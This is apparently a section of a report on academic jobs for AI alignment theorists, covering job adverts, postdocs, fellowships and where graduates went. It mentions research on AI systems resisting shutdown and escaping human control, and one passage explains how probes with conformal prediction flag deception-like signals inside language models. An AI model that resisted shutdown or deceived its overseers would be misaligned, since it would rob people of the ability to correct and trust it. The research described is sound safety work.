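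FLI doesn't record what its members wrote their theses on, but a few of them have certainly worked on alignment theory. "The Off-Switch Game" has four authors, three of whom are on the list. Conitzer is on it too, and he and those three had all joined by April 2024. Those who joined later include Andrea Lincoln, who advises AISI's Alignment Project. Turner and Carey were also on the list in April 2024, but under a separate heading for AI researchers that includes doctoral students and company employees.

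A second list gives a better idea of what safety professors work on. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, an undated list from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sorts 58 academics by area: 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability, seven under techniques for human feedback, four under the security of machine learning, and the rest under other areas. The four named areas, which consist mostly of experiments on trained models, account for 35 of the 58.

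None of the areas is theory. Two people are under "multi-agent alignment", the heading closest to Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on delegation, and four are under measuring and forecasting risks. The other 17 are in a mixed category, which may include some theorists. A student looking for a supervisor in alignment theory therefore has perhaps 20 names to start from, and many of those will be experimenters too.

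### What universities mean by "safety"

AI safety hardly appeared in computing job advertisements in the autumn of 2023. Wills recorded 1,508 mentions of particular topics that season, and his list has no entry for safety or alignment, though it includes the metaverse, mainframe computing and music. He may have counted a few AI-safety advertisements under "responsible AI" or AI ethics, but probably not many.

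No equivalent list for later years covers safety. Web searches of job boards, mailing lists and university pages found six advertisements for faculty posts from late 2024 onwards that mention AI safety or alignment. One dates from 2024, two from 2025 and two from 2026. The sixth has no date, but the post starts in September 2026. There may have been more, because the search was in English and many universities take advertisements down once they have closed. These removals also make old advertisements harder to find than new ones, so these results can't show how fast the number of advertisements grew.

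The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* post, from June 2025, is in a group that studies the safety of complex computer-based systems and has long worked with manufacturers such as Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover. Engineers in this field list the ways a machine could fail, trace what each failure would cause and collect evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The post has the most promising title for alignment theorists, but York wanted someone who had already published work combining these methods with AI.

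A year later, the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) asked for knowledge of software safety analysis and of mainstream AI methods such as deep learning. York may have been advertising a second post or trying again to fill the first, so the six advertisements represent at least five posts. Carey's theorem about shutdown might well interest York's engineers, but he would have to learn their methods to meet the requirements.

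The University of Warwick's *Assistant Professor* advertisement, from September 2025, mentions AI alignment by name, which is unusual. The role involves leading research on the safety of large language models in autonomous transport on land, in the air and at sea. The duties include fine-tuning models for safety-critical uses and developing new alignment methods. Here "alignment" means making a particular kind of trained model behave well in a vehicle, and a candidate who had never trained such a model would have little chance.

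Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" first among five areas of interest. It defines the phrase as adversarial AI (attacks that trick a system into making mistakes), platform integrity, bot detection and secure systems. The other areas include hate speech, misinformation and bias. Someone with a thesis on corrigibility would be competing with people whose doctorates were on bot detection. Binghamton also says it may not sponsor an H-1B visa, a common work permit for foreign professors in the United States, which would probably rule out many candidates from foreign universities such as Oxford.

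The computing job that best matches alignment theory is the University of Colorado Boulder's *Tenured/Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy and Scalable AI Systems*, posted in late 2024. The university sought candidates who could use automated reasoning and formal methods to analyze the safety and fairness of AI systems. Researchers in formal methods state exactly what a program must do and then prove that it always does it. Much of alignment theory is about the first step, since nobody has yet specified precisely what goals a corrigible agent should have.

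A logician who works on the two-banknote puzzle would share at least some tools with these researchers, because the program in the puzzle chooses by searching for proofs. But Colorado also asked for interests in computer systems or programming languages, and many alignment theorists have neither interest.

The sixth advertisement, listed in PhilJobs' *All active job listings* in mid-October 2026, is for a tenure-track assistant or associate professor of philosophy in "AI Ethics or Safety", with any second area. Any AI ethicist could apply, as well as philosophers who have written on shutdown.

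| Advertised | Employer | What "safety" or "alignment" covers | Suitable for an alignment theorist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | University of Colorado Boulder | Automated reasoning and formal methods | Possibly |
| June 2025 | University of York | Safety analysis of engineered systems | Unlikely |
| September 2025 | University of Warwick | Language models in transport | Unlikely |
| Undated, for September 2026 | Binghamton University | Adversarial attacks, bots, secure systems | Unlikely |
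| June 2026 | University of York | Safety analysis of engineered systems | Unlikely |
| October 2026 | Philosophy department on PhilJobs | AI safety as an alternative to AI ethics | Possibly, for a philosopher |

Only one of the six advertisements, Binghamton's, is for an American computing post starting in 2026. Departments advertised about 588 computing posts for that year. The search must have missed some AI-safety posts, but there would have to be about 30 of them to make up even 5 per cent of the market.

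A looser definition of safety would give a much larger number of posts. The University of Arizona's advertisement for *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence*, with a December 2025 deadline, covers several posts in AI-driven cybersecurity or in trustworthy, explainable or fair AI. The University of Georgia has advertised two posts, one in AI security and one in system security. Old Dominion University, in Virginia, set up a "Trustworthy AI" hiring programme across several departments, in which the computing post was in cybersecurity. None of the three universities used the word "safety" to describe these jobs.

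Other universities use similar labels for quite different work. *Tenure-Track Hiring in Human-Centered & Responsible AI @ UT Austin* (Lease, 2024) announced up to two posts in "human-centered, ethical, and responsible" AI. *Lecturer in AI & Cybersecurity* (King's College London, 2025) advertised a permanent post in informatics. Adding all these to the list would more than double the number of posts, but probably wouldn't add one for which a thesis on agent foundations was a natural fit. Anyone who claims that AI-safety hiring has boomed should therefore say which of these jobs they are counting.

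### How outside money creates posts

A university may pay a permanent professor for 30 years, while a research grant typically lasts only a few. A donor can create a permanent post by funding the first years, if the university then takes over, or by giving enough capital to fund the post indefinitely. Smaller sums can make a candidate more attractive by paying for her students, but they rarely create the job.

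York's 2025 post starts as a three-year research fellowship supported by a gift from the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation, then becomes a lectureship in 2028, which York presumably pays for. The post began with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation that has run since 2018. The arrangement gives the university a future lecturer at little immediate cost and gives the lecturer three years with few teaching duties. Candidates had to present a plan for one of three priority areas, which limited who could apply. According to the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2025), applications were open for only four weeks, from 11 June to 8 July.

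Gifts to an endowment can last longer because the university invests the money and spends a small part of it each year. Tufts University says in *Open Positions* that a new endowment will support its AI institute and an expected five tenure-track hires over several years. If Tufts spent 4 per cent a year, for example, it would need an endowment of $5 million to fund a professor who cost $200,000 a year. Tufts was also looking for a director to shape the institute's research, so a theorist's chances there may depend largely on who gets that job.

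Universities also spend their own money on new institutes. The University of Manchester is investing £4.73 million in "AI Trust and Security", which will pay for lecturers, research associates and doctoral students. One of the jobs, advertised in the university's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in AI Trust and Security (Criminology)* (2026), is for someone who combines AI with criminology. A large investment in AI can thus create posts in departments where alignment theorists are unlikely to look for work or to be the strongest candidates.

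The largest plan is at Johns Hopkins University. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) describes the university's Data Science and AI Institute as a five-year, $2 billion effort with over 100 new tenure-track posts. If Johns Hopkins spreads these evenly, it will hire about 20 people a year, roughly one for every 30 computer science posts that universities advertised for 2026, though some of those hired may work in other fields.

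The plan shows how far AI money can protect hiring from wider cuts. Johns Hopkins lost $800 million in federal funding in 2025 and cut 2,000 jobs, yet its computer science department expected to make several offers at all ranks, according to the university's *Tenure-Track Faculty 2025-2026*. Neither the department's call for applications nor Sternlicht's account of the plan mentions posts set aside for safety. Johns Hopkins also intends to enrol 750 doctoral students, about seven for every new professor, so in the long run it will add many more candidates to the academic job market than posts. The institute had received hundreds of applications for its professorships by June 2025, according to Anton Dahbura, who directs another of the university's institutes.

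Philosophers can benefit from institutes like these. *UAlbany hiring in Philosophy of AI* (2022) describes a plan by the University at Albany, in New York, to hire dozens of professors across disciplines for a new AI institute. One tenure-track post was in philosophy. The person hired would have to teach AI ethics, but the search was also open to specialists in philosophy of mind and philosophy of science, which would have suited a candidate like Herrmann. The department advertised the post in December 2022 and began reading applications on 12 January, so a candidate who stopped checking for jobs after the autumn would have missed it.

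Research grants usually pay for people on fixed-term contracts. *Post-doc in AI safety at King's College London* (2025) offers a two-year post funded by a grant from Open Philanthropy, which also funded Carey's studies. The project will use probes, which check the numbers inside a language model for signs of something like deception, and will give statistical guarantees about how often the probes are wrong.

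One of the project's techniques, conformal prediction, works roughly as follows. Researchers run a probe on 99 honest answers, rank the suspicion scores from lowest to highest, and set an alarm to go off at anything above the 95th score. If the next honest answer comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works.

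A statistician could prove new theorems in this kind of project, but they would be about methods for checking trained models, whereas the theorems of Soares and colleagues or Thornley are about what an agent would want. So a funder can support a lot of mathematics as AI safety without supporting alignment theory.

Some money reaches theory, for instance through AISI's Alignment Project. Such grants probably help theorists most once they have a post and can use the money to pay students and postdocs. FLI's funding for its members' students works similarly.

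Universities also usually give new computing professors start-up funds to pay for students and equipment until their first grant arrives. An alignment theorist needs less start-up money than someone who trains large models. A department short of money might count this in her favour, although it would save nothing on her salary.

Warwick's post depends on outside money in a different way. It is an "Assistant Professor (Research)" position tied to several projects funded by Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. Someone in a job like this probably depends more on winning further grants than an ordinary lecturer does, although the title sounds like an American tenure-track post.

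### Whether alignment theorists benefit

The best available evidence, the wording of the job advertisements, suggests that theorists have gained little directly from this growth. Two of the six posts might have been open to them, and neither was meant mainly for them. A more direct test would be to list everyone universities have hired for AI safety since 2023 and read their theses, but nobody seems to have done this. It would also be difficult, because universities rarely announce which advertisement a new professor answered.

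The growth could still help alignment theorists indirectly. Most academics in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Every department that hires someone in AI safety gains a colleague who may know the term, can explain a candidate's thesis to the rest of the committee and can suggest people to write letters. The new hires can also referee for journals and conferences. If experiments on language models make professors take the risk of misbehaving AI seriously, those professors may also take more interest in theorems about why a machine would resist being switched off.

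This argument is strongest where the new colleagues work on problems close to alignment theory. Someone who tests whether language models resist shutdown has a good reason to know about corrigibility, but an expert in bot detection has no more reason to than any other computer scientist. Several of the posts above were for people in fields like bot detection, and hiring more safety professors who work on cybersecurity won't necessarily add readers for a thesis on embedded agency.

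New safety faculty could also make it harder for alignment theorists to get hired. A small department may not want a second safety professor, and experimenters may expect theorists to test their proposed remedies on real models. These effects probably vary a great deal between departments, and there is no good evidence on how often either occurs.

Competition from companies might help theorists more. Sternlicht reports that professors earn an average of $155,000 a year and that companies pay researchers with doctorates up to five times as much. In 2023, about 70 per cent of people with doctorates relevant to AI took jobs in the private sector, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Companies presumably compete hardest for people who can build and test large models. A department that keeps losing such candidates could hire a theorist, who is likely to have fewer high-paying offers. But CRA's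 figures on failed searches suggest that some departments leave the post empty instead.

Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Sternlicht that universities have become more important for unusual research because companies concentrate on language models. That is a reason for universities to value a subject like agent foundations, but it doesn't show that they do, and Bari was talking mainly about alternative designs for AI systems.

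Some of the best openings for alignment theorists are currently in advertisements that don't mention safety. In late 2024, the University of Rochester's *Tenure-track Assistant Professor of Computer Science (Artificial Intelligence)* listed learning theory first among three areas, with a preference for work related to deep learning. Boston University's *CDS Launches AI Cluster Hiring Initiative* announced three years of hiring from 2023 and included the foundations of AI, in partnership with the departments of computer science and of mathematics and statistics. Someone who had proved results like Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds would have been a more natural candidate at either university than at York or Binghamton.

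She could move towards alignment once she had the job. The full professors who joined FLI's list after April 2024 probably did something similar, since they already had senior posts when they declared an interest in safety. An assistant professor has less freedom, because she must publish enough to win tenure, and the people who judge her will mostly be specialists in the field she was hired in.

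## Postdoctoral posts and fellowships

An alignment theorist has a better chance of getting a postdoc than a faculty post, because she usually has to convince only one professor rather than a whole department. That professor normally knows the subject already.

The university also risks much less money on a postdoc than on a professor. New York University pays its postdocs in the philosophy of AI $62,500 a year, so a two-year appointment costs $125,000 in salary. A professor who earns the average salary of $155,000 and stays for 30 years costs about $4.7 million.

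A drawback of postdoctoral posts is that the money is often for a particular project. A professor wins a grant to answer a question and hires a postdoc to work on it until the grant runs out. An independent fellowship gives the money to the postdoc, who chooses her own question and finds a university to host her. Research centres usually have a broad subject and let their fellows choose questions within it.

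None of the employers described here seems to have published how many people applied, so there are no success rates to compare with those for faculty posts.

### Posts on a professor's project

The London School of Economics' *Research Officer in Economic Theory and AI Alignment* (2026) is a rare advertisement for someone to prove theorems about controlling advanced AI systems. The economists Matthew Levy and Balazs Szentes lead the project with a grant from AISI. They plan to use evolutionary game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested parties do what the designer wants. The post pays £43,277 to £51,714 a year and involves no teaching.

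Candidates needed a doctorate in economics, which rules out Carey, Turner and Herrmann, although someone who had written about the shutdown button would know much of the subject. The contract is advertised as permanent, but the grant funds it only until 31 December 2027.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Job Opening* advertises a postdoc in the mathematical foundations of AI, focused on alignment. It accepts doctorates in computer science, electrical engineering, applied mathematics, statistics and related fields. Three professors supervise the post, which started in July 2026 and lasts a year, with a possible renewal. They want methods that make language models and image generators satisfy safety constraints, supported by both proofs and competitive experimental results. Someone who had proved regret bounds like Appel and Kosoy's would have the mathematical background, but she would have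 to start training models and postpone further work on her thesis topic.

Other AI safety posts are further from theory. Carnegie Mellon University sought someone with a background in machine learning, natural language processing and human–computer interaction for its *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety*, a two-year post in its college of information systems and public policy. MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing, wants a postdoc to run experiments on questions such as whether one can predict that a system will be safe before training it. The pay is $65,000 to $75,000. Carnegie Mellon's *Postdoctoral Fellow* post is a one-year collaboration with the safety organisation FAR.AI that builds on research into how language models affect people.

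For philosophers, New York University's *Post-Doctoral Associate/Research Scientist* offered up to three posts of one or two years from September 2025, with no teaching. Grants to the philosopher David Chalmers for work on artificial consciousness and related topics funded the posts. A thesis on incomplete preferences could touch on one of those topics, whether AI systems have minds, but candidates would probably need to have written about minds directly. The university later advertised the posts again for 2026, according to the job site of the AI association AAAI.

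The best match for embedded agency is in a computer science department. Carnegie Mellon University's *Post Doctoral Fellow* (2023) advertises a post in Conitzer's lab for research on "rethinking the foundations of game theory and decision theory for advanced AI agents". The post is open to people with doctorates in computer science, philosophy, economic theory or mathematics, and the advertisement lists formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief) among the useful backgrounds. Herrmann could have applied with his thesis as it was, and so could someone who worked on the two-banknote puzzle. A thesis on corrigibility would suit the post less well, because the lab's main aim is to get AI agents to cooperate, though one on the off-switch game might be suitable.

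Carnegie Mellon's postdoc in game and decision theory for AI lasts one or two years. The post has come up more than once. *Postdoc in Game and Decision Theory for AI, Carnegie Mellon University (USA)*, a notice from the ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam, advertised the same job with a deadline in November 2021. Still, a single lab is unlikely to hire more than one or two such postdocs a year.

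### Research centres

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell directs, is the most obvious centre for someone with a thesis on corrigibility, since three of its faculty wrote "The Off-Switch Game" with Hadfield-Menell. According to CHAI's *Work With Us*, its research fellowship lasts two years, with a possible third, and gives fellows "considerable freedom" to choose projects. The suggested topics include the theoretical foundations of agent architecture and the structure of human preferences. Candidates need a doctorate in computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics, but no previous work on controlling AI, so an alignment theorist will compete with applicants from across those fields.

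CHAI does not say how many fellowships it has awarded since *Postdoc fellowships available at Berkeley* (Russell, 2021) invited applications for the first ones. Its *Our People* page lists seven research fellows, though parts of the page are out of date. One fellow, Michael Cohen, plainly does alignment theory. He studies when advanced agents would escape human control, and idealised designs for agents that would not escape. Another mixes theory and experiments. Others work on reinforcement learning, communication between people and machines, or policy, so even at CHAI most fellows are not alignment theorists.

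The centre also hires more senior staff. The University of California, Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advertises a salary of $124,200 to $156,000, roughly two to two and a half times that of the New York posts. The job lasts one year unless there is money to extend it. The work includes formal frameworks for safe AI and a lot of programming and testing.

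The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) began as a lab at Charles University in Prague and recruited postdocs to work on formal theories. Its more recent jobs focus more on language models. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertises contracts of one or two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, at $80,000 to $300,000. One job has "agent foundations" in its title, but the work is turning ideas about the psychology of AI into machine-learning experiments. A theorist might prefer the job on "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of society, because it could include theoretical work on interactions among many agents.

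### Fellowships that a candidate can take with her

The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowship is the most obvious source of funding for continuing alignment thesis research. It pays $80,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, plus $10,000 for research expenses. The University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* says the fellowship can last up to three years.

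The research FLI says it supports includes formal theories that help predict and prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, and ways to give AI systems objectives that don't reward dangerous behaviour. Theses on embedded agency and corrigibility could qualify. But stopping self-driving cars from crashing does not normally count, so FLI would probably turn down much of the work that York and Warwick wanted from their new lecturers.

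The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has awarded very few postdoctoral fellowships. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four winners: one in 2022, one in 2023 and two in 2024. It lists none for 2025 or 2026, although FLI lists new doctoral fellows in both years. FLI is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for a decision, so students who finish in 2027 cannot count on this fellowship.

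Independent fellows still need a host. Applicants for FLI's award had to find a mentor, typically a professor, who would promise in writing to support their research, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*. Finding a mentor is easier than convincing a hiring committee, because the mentor gets a colleague without having to fund the fellow's salary, but it requires a professor who wants to supervise alignment theory.

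The table lists the main openings. Some have closed, but similar posts may appear again.

| Post | Background wanted | Length | Pay per year | Would it take the thesis as it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University, Conitzer's lab | Computing, philosophy, economic theory or mathematics | 1–2 years | Not given | Yes for embedded agency, perhaps for corrigibility |
| CHAI research fellowship | Computing, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics | 2–3 years | Berkeley scale | Yes, from a technical department |
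| Future of Life Institute fellowship | A plan for research on catastrophic risk, and a mentor | Up to 3 years | $80,000 | Yes, but suspended |
| London School of Economics | Economics | To December 2027 | £43,277–£51,714 | Only from an economist |
| Kulveit's group, ACS | Varies by job | 1–2 years | $80,000–$300,000 | Possibly |
| New York University | Philosophy of AI and of mind | 1–2 years | $62,500 | Unlikely |
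| University of Pennsylvania | Engineering, computing, applied mathematics or statistics | 1 year, renewable | Not given | Unlikely |
| Carnegie Mellon University, AI safety | Machine learning and language processing | 2 years | Not given | No |
| MIT FutureTech | Machine-learning experiments | Not given | $65,000–$75,000 | No |

Only three of these nine would clearly have accepted such a thesis, and one of them has stopped taking applications. Candidates willing to change topic have more options.

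### The Oxford institutes that closed

Until recently, Oxford had two institutes that gave posts to people with unusual questions about AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. Its publications include "Safely interruptible agents" (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. Soares and colleagues had posed a similar problem a year earlier.

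FHI closed on 16 April 2024 but had stopped being much use to job-seekers well before then. FHI says Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Oxford Times reports that Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow, blamed "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". Both accounts come from the institute's side.

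The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which worked on philosophy, economics and psychology, ran from 2018 to the end of July 2025. Its closure probably matters more to philosophers who work on corrigibility. Thornley was on its staff when he wrote about the shutdown problem, and four of the 13 philosophy papers that GPI lists under risks from AI are his work on that problem. Thorstad, his critic, was also on the staff.

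GPI does not give a reason for closing. It relied on donations for at least part of its running costs, and Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling £2,395,000. Outside money had let both institutes study topics that a philosophy department might not have funded, but FHI's freeze shows that a host university can stop an institute from hiring even if donors are willing to pay.

According to FHI's farewell statement, AI companies, government agencies, non-profits and specialised academic centres now pursue its topics. That is probably true, and people who only want to do the research may have more places to go than in 2015. But jobs at companies and non-profits aren't university posts, and philosophers have lost more than computer scientists because the remaining academic centres often want technical doctorates. CHAI's fellowship, for instance, does not list philosophy among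 the doctorates it accepts.

### The calendar of a two-year post

Postdoc vacancies tend to appear later in the year than faculty ones, so a student in her final year can apply for professorships in the autumn, then for postdocs in the winter and spring if she has no offer. The London post opened on 9 February and closed on 1 March. The New York post was advertised on 12 March 2025 with a deadline of 30 March. According to the advertisement, a new grant had put it outside the usual calendar for philosophy jobs. But some deadlines are earlier. Carnegie Mellon's AI-safety post closed on 21 November 2025 and FLI's fellowship on 5 January 2026, and Albany required its own applicants' paperwork by 19 December.

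A postdoc on a two-year contract has only about 15 months in the post before many faculty applications are due. If she starts in September 2027, her contract will end in August 2029, and she will need a faculty job that starts that autumn. Universities will advertise most of those jobs between August and November 2028, and many applications will be due by December or early January. A list on Academic Jobs from the 2025–26 season gives closing dates between mid-December and mid-January for tenure-track posts in computing and AI, though many of them fall on the same day, which may be the website's default.

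A postdoc who arrives in September 2027 and applies for jobs in autumn 2028 has little time to publish new work. In recent years NeurIPS has taken submissions in May and announced decisions in September, so a paper she wants to list as accepted must be ready by May 2028, eight months after she arrives. COLT, which published Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, usually closes in February, which would give her five months. She also has to move and learn a new project in that time. If she is a philosopher, a journal may easily take six months to review a paper and then reject it.

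| Length of post from September 2027 | Last hiring season before it ends | Time from arrival to the last NeurIPS deadline before that season |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Autumn 2027 | None |
| Two years | Autumn 2028 | 8 months |
| Three years | Autumn 2029 | 20 months |

A researcher in a one-year post has to apply for faculty jobs within weeks of arriving, so the hiring committee will see the same thesis chapters it would have seen a year earlier. A third year more than doubles the time for new work before applying, so a three-year fellowship may be worth more to someone who wants a faculty job than a better-paid two-year post. Researchers can post papers online before any referee accepts them, but these will count for less with the committee.

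If the new researcher started the London post on the last permitted date, 1 September 2026, she would have 16 months of funding. To start a faculty job in September 2027, she would have to apply almost at once and leave the project early. If she applied a year later, she would have no salary for about eight months between the end of her funding in December 2027 and the start of her new job, unless the school found money to extend the post.

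A new supervisor can improve a postdoc's job prospects more quickly than new papers can. After a year of working with her, Russell or Conitzer could write a letter comparing her with other young AI researchers, and most computing departments would recognise the writer's name. If her earlier letters came from researchers outside universities, such a letter could be the most valuable thing she gets from the post.

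### Whether the posts lead to faculty jobs

In computing, a postdoc is a normal route to a professorship, and 38 per cent of the new assistant professors in CRA's data came from one. That figure covers only people who got the job, so it doesn't show how many postdocs tried to become professors and failed.

Computing departments told CRA that about half of the new doctorates they had hired became postdocs. If the same was true of all 488 graduates known to have gone into academia, roughly 250 people started a postdoc that year. Doctoral departments gave about 115 assistant professorships to former postdocs, or a little under one for every two people starting a postdoc. If the graduates whose jobs CRA didn't know took postdocs at the same rate, about 340 people started one, and the ratio falls to one in three.

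Perhaps a third to a half of computing postdocs become professors at departments that award doctorates, though the true share could well lie outside that range. Some of the 115 had come from abroad or from other disciplines, which makes the estimate too high, but leaving out colleges without doctoral students makes it too low. The estimate also doesn't show whether the postdoc helped, since some of the strongest candidates never needed one.

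There is hardly any evidence about what jobs alignment theorists get after a postdoc. CHAI's list of alumni includes three former postdocs and research fellows. Two are now assistant professors and one works at Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence for alignment theory, because the list may leave people out and the two professors work on causal inference and robotics, which departments already know how to hire for. Nobody seems to have published the later jobs of postdocs who worked on agent foundations.

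A postdoc is most likely to help if it fills a gap in the candidate's file. At Pennsylvania she would be expected to write for leading machine-learning conferences, and at the London School of Economics for economics journals. Kulveit says ACS also publishes papers that universities can recognise, which leaves its staff "more traditional academic jobs as a backup". If she spends the two years writing more forum posts on embedded agency, the gap will probably still be there when she next applies to hiring committees.

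A postdoc whose faculty search fails can usually still go to a company. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires its fellows to agree to give half of their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing. A former fellow earning $400,000 a year would give away $200,000 and owe income tax on at least part of the rest.

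## Where graduates with alignment-theory theses went

A thesis on alignment theory can lead to a faculty job. Daniel Herrmann, whose thesis was about agents that see themselves as part of nature, is now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Caspar Oesterheld studied safe Pareto improvements and bounded rationality as a doctoral student and then joined a non-profit. Public information doesn't show how common either outcome is, because such graduates are few and some are hard to trace.

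### Eight careers

The table lists eight people who work on alignment, decision theory or the philosophy of AI and whose jobs appear on their own web pages or an employer's. Only Herrmann and Oesterheld are known to have worked on alignment theory for their doctorates. The others are included for comparison.

| Person | Thesis title, or research area | Doctorate | Jobs since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Herrmann | *Naturalizing Decision Theory* | Philosophy, UC Irvine, 2023 | Assistant professor, UNC Chapel Hill |
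| Sven Neth | *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* | Philosophy, UC Berkeley, 2023 | Assistant professor, later associate professor, Pittsburgh |
| Elliott Thornley | *Papers in Population Ethics* | Philosophy, Oxford, 2023 | Fellow, Center for AI Safety; postdoc, Global Priorities Institute |
| Gerard Rothfus | Decision theory | Philosophy, UC Irvine | Two postdocs; assistant professor, Texas Christian University |
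| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Philosophy of AI | Toronto, 2021 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon; research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Game theory and learning theory | Computing, Carnegie Mellon, about 2026 | Researcher, Redwood Research |
| Adam Gleave | Reinforcement learning | AI, UC Berkeley, 2022 | Co-founder and chief executive, FAR.AI |
| David Krueger | Deep learning | Deep learning, 2021 | Assistant professor, Cambridge, then Montreal |

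Four of the five philosophers became professors, compared with one of the three people from computing. The fifth philosopher, Thornley, was last confirmed in a postdoc at an institute that has since closed. Grouping people by how they frame their work gives a similar split. All three whose main subject is decision theory are professors, while Oesterheld, who framed his work as game theory and learning theory, left the university.

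These counts probably overstate philosophers' success. Philosophy departments usually have a web page for every professor, whereas companies rarely list their researchers, so a search finds professors more easily than anyone else. It would almost certainly miss a graduate who gave up research to teach in a school or write software. Nobody in the table did that, but some people with similar theses may have. The categories also overlap. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's PhilPeople profile shows her working for a university and an AI company at the same time.

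The theses by Everitt, Turner, Dennis and Carey are clearer examples of alignment theory than most in the table, but the four graduates' current jobs are unconfirmed. With Herrmann and Oesterheld, they make a group of six, of whom between one and five could be professors.

Even with a complete record, six people would be too few to give a reliable estimate of a graduate's chance of a faculty post. For computing graduates in general, the pessimistic and optimistic estimates were roughly one in ten and one in four. The probability that exactly one of the six became a professor would be 35 per cent under the first estimate and 36 per cent under the second, so that result would give almost no reason to prefer either.

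### Three decision theorists

Herrmann's application would have looked familiar to a philosophy hiring committee. In his thesis, he lists five refereed articles, three in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, one in *Synthese* and one in *Philosophy of Science*. He wrote one with Brian Skyrms, a member of his thesis committee. None of the titles mentions AI, although two of the articles concern learning theory. One is about when a learner's conclusions are probably approximately correct, and the other about how to combine the predictions of several experts.

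The thesis opens with Keats's unfinished poem *Hyperion* and asks how anyone subject to natural law can make choices that matter. Herrmann later gives two reasons for the way he defines naturalism, the first from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and the second from embedded agency. He studies ideally rational agents and sets aside those with limited computing power, which are a large part of what alignment researchers mean by embedded agency.

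Daniel Herrmann was open about his interest in AI. He was a fellow of PIBBSS, an alignment research programme, and his forum profile describes him as a "decision theorist, formal epistemologist, and philosopher of AI". A department looking for any one of the three could have considered him, and it is unclear which UNC wanted.

Neth is a good comparison because he finished in the same year and also wrote about rational choice. The abstract of his thesis, *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023), begins with the odd consequences that standard decision theory has for people with any irrational preferences, a topic with no obvious connection to AI. He was an assistant professor soon afterwards, according to the University of Pittsburgh's page *Sven Neth*, but a newer Pittsburgh page with the same title lists him as an associate professor. Promotion less than three years after his doctorate would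 be fast, so one of the pages may be wrong about his rank.

Rothfus studied in the same department as Herrmann, who thanks him in the thesis as "the ideal skeptical friend". Rothfus held postdocs at UNC Chapel Hill and Konstanz in Germany before his current job in philosophy, politics and economics, according to PhilPeople's *Gerard Joseph Rothfus*.

All three people, who had similar interests, became professors, but only Herrmann is known to have written about embedded agency in his thesis. The subject didn't stop him from getting a job. It may have helped, since many philosophy departments want someone who knows about AI, but three careers are too few to establish that.

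Thornley, by contrast, moved into alignment after his doctorate. His thesis, which PhilPeople lists under 2023, is about population ethics, the study of choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. He had published on the subject in philosophy journals before he worked on shutdown. In 2023 he was a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and then a postdoc at the Global Priorities Institute, according to the University of Oxford's page *Elliott Thornley*. The Center for AI Safety's page of the same title lists his subjects as coherence and corrigibility.

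Establishing a record in a subject philosophers already know before moving to alignment gives a job-seeker an advantage. Thornley had such a record before he asked philosophers to read theorems about a shutdown button. But a student who cares mostly about alignment would have to spend several years on something else first, and would need an employer willing to pay for the change of subject.

### From Carnegie Mellon to a non-profit

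Oesterheld also presented his research in terms familiar to an established discipline. The Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld* describes most of it as learning-theoretic and game-theoretic questions about AI agents with conflicting objectives. While still a student, he was assistant director of Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Few students get such experience, which a hiring committee would probably have valued.

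Caspar Oesterheld seems to have finished his doctorate recently. Filan (2026) introduced him as a doctoral student in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, released in February 2026, though the interview may have been recorded earlier. He has since completed the degree and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, according to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

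At Redwood he tries to make AI models better at conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions whose answers nobody can check and where argument is the best way to make progress. Much of this work has been with Anthropic. MATS still lists agent foundations among his interests, but the job sounds closer to empirical AI safety than to proving theorems about delegation. Someone who leaves a university to keep working on alignment may therefore end up doing less theory.

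Adam Gleave also left academia. He wrote his doctorate under Stuart Russell at Berkeley and then co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research institute, as he recounts in *Adam Gleave*. Michael Cohen, a theorist, is still at a university, but his research fellowship at Russell's centre is temporary.

### Turning down a professorship

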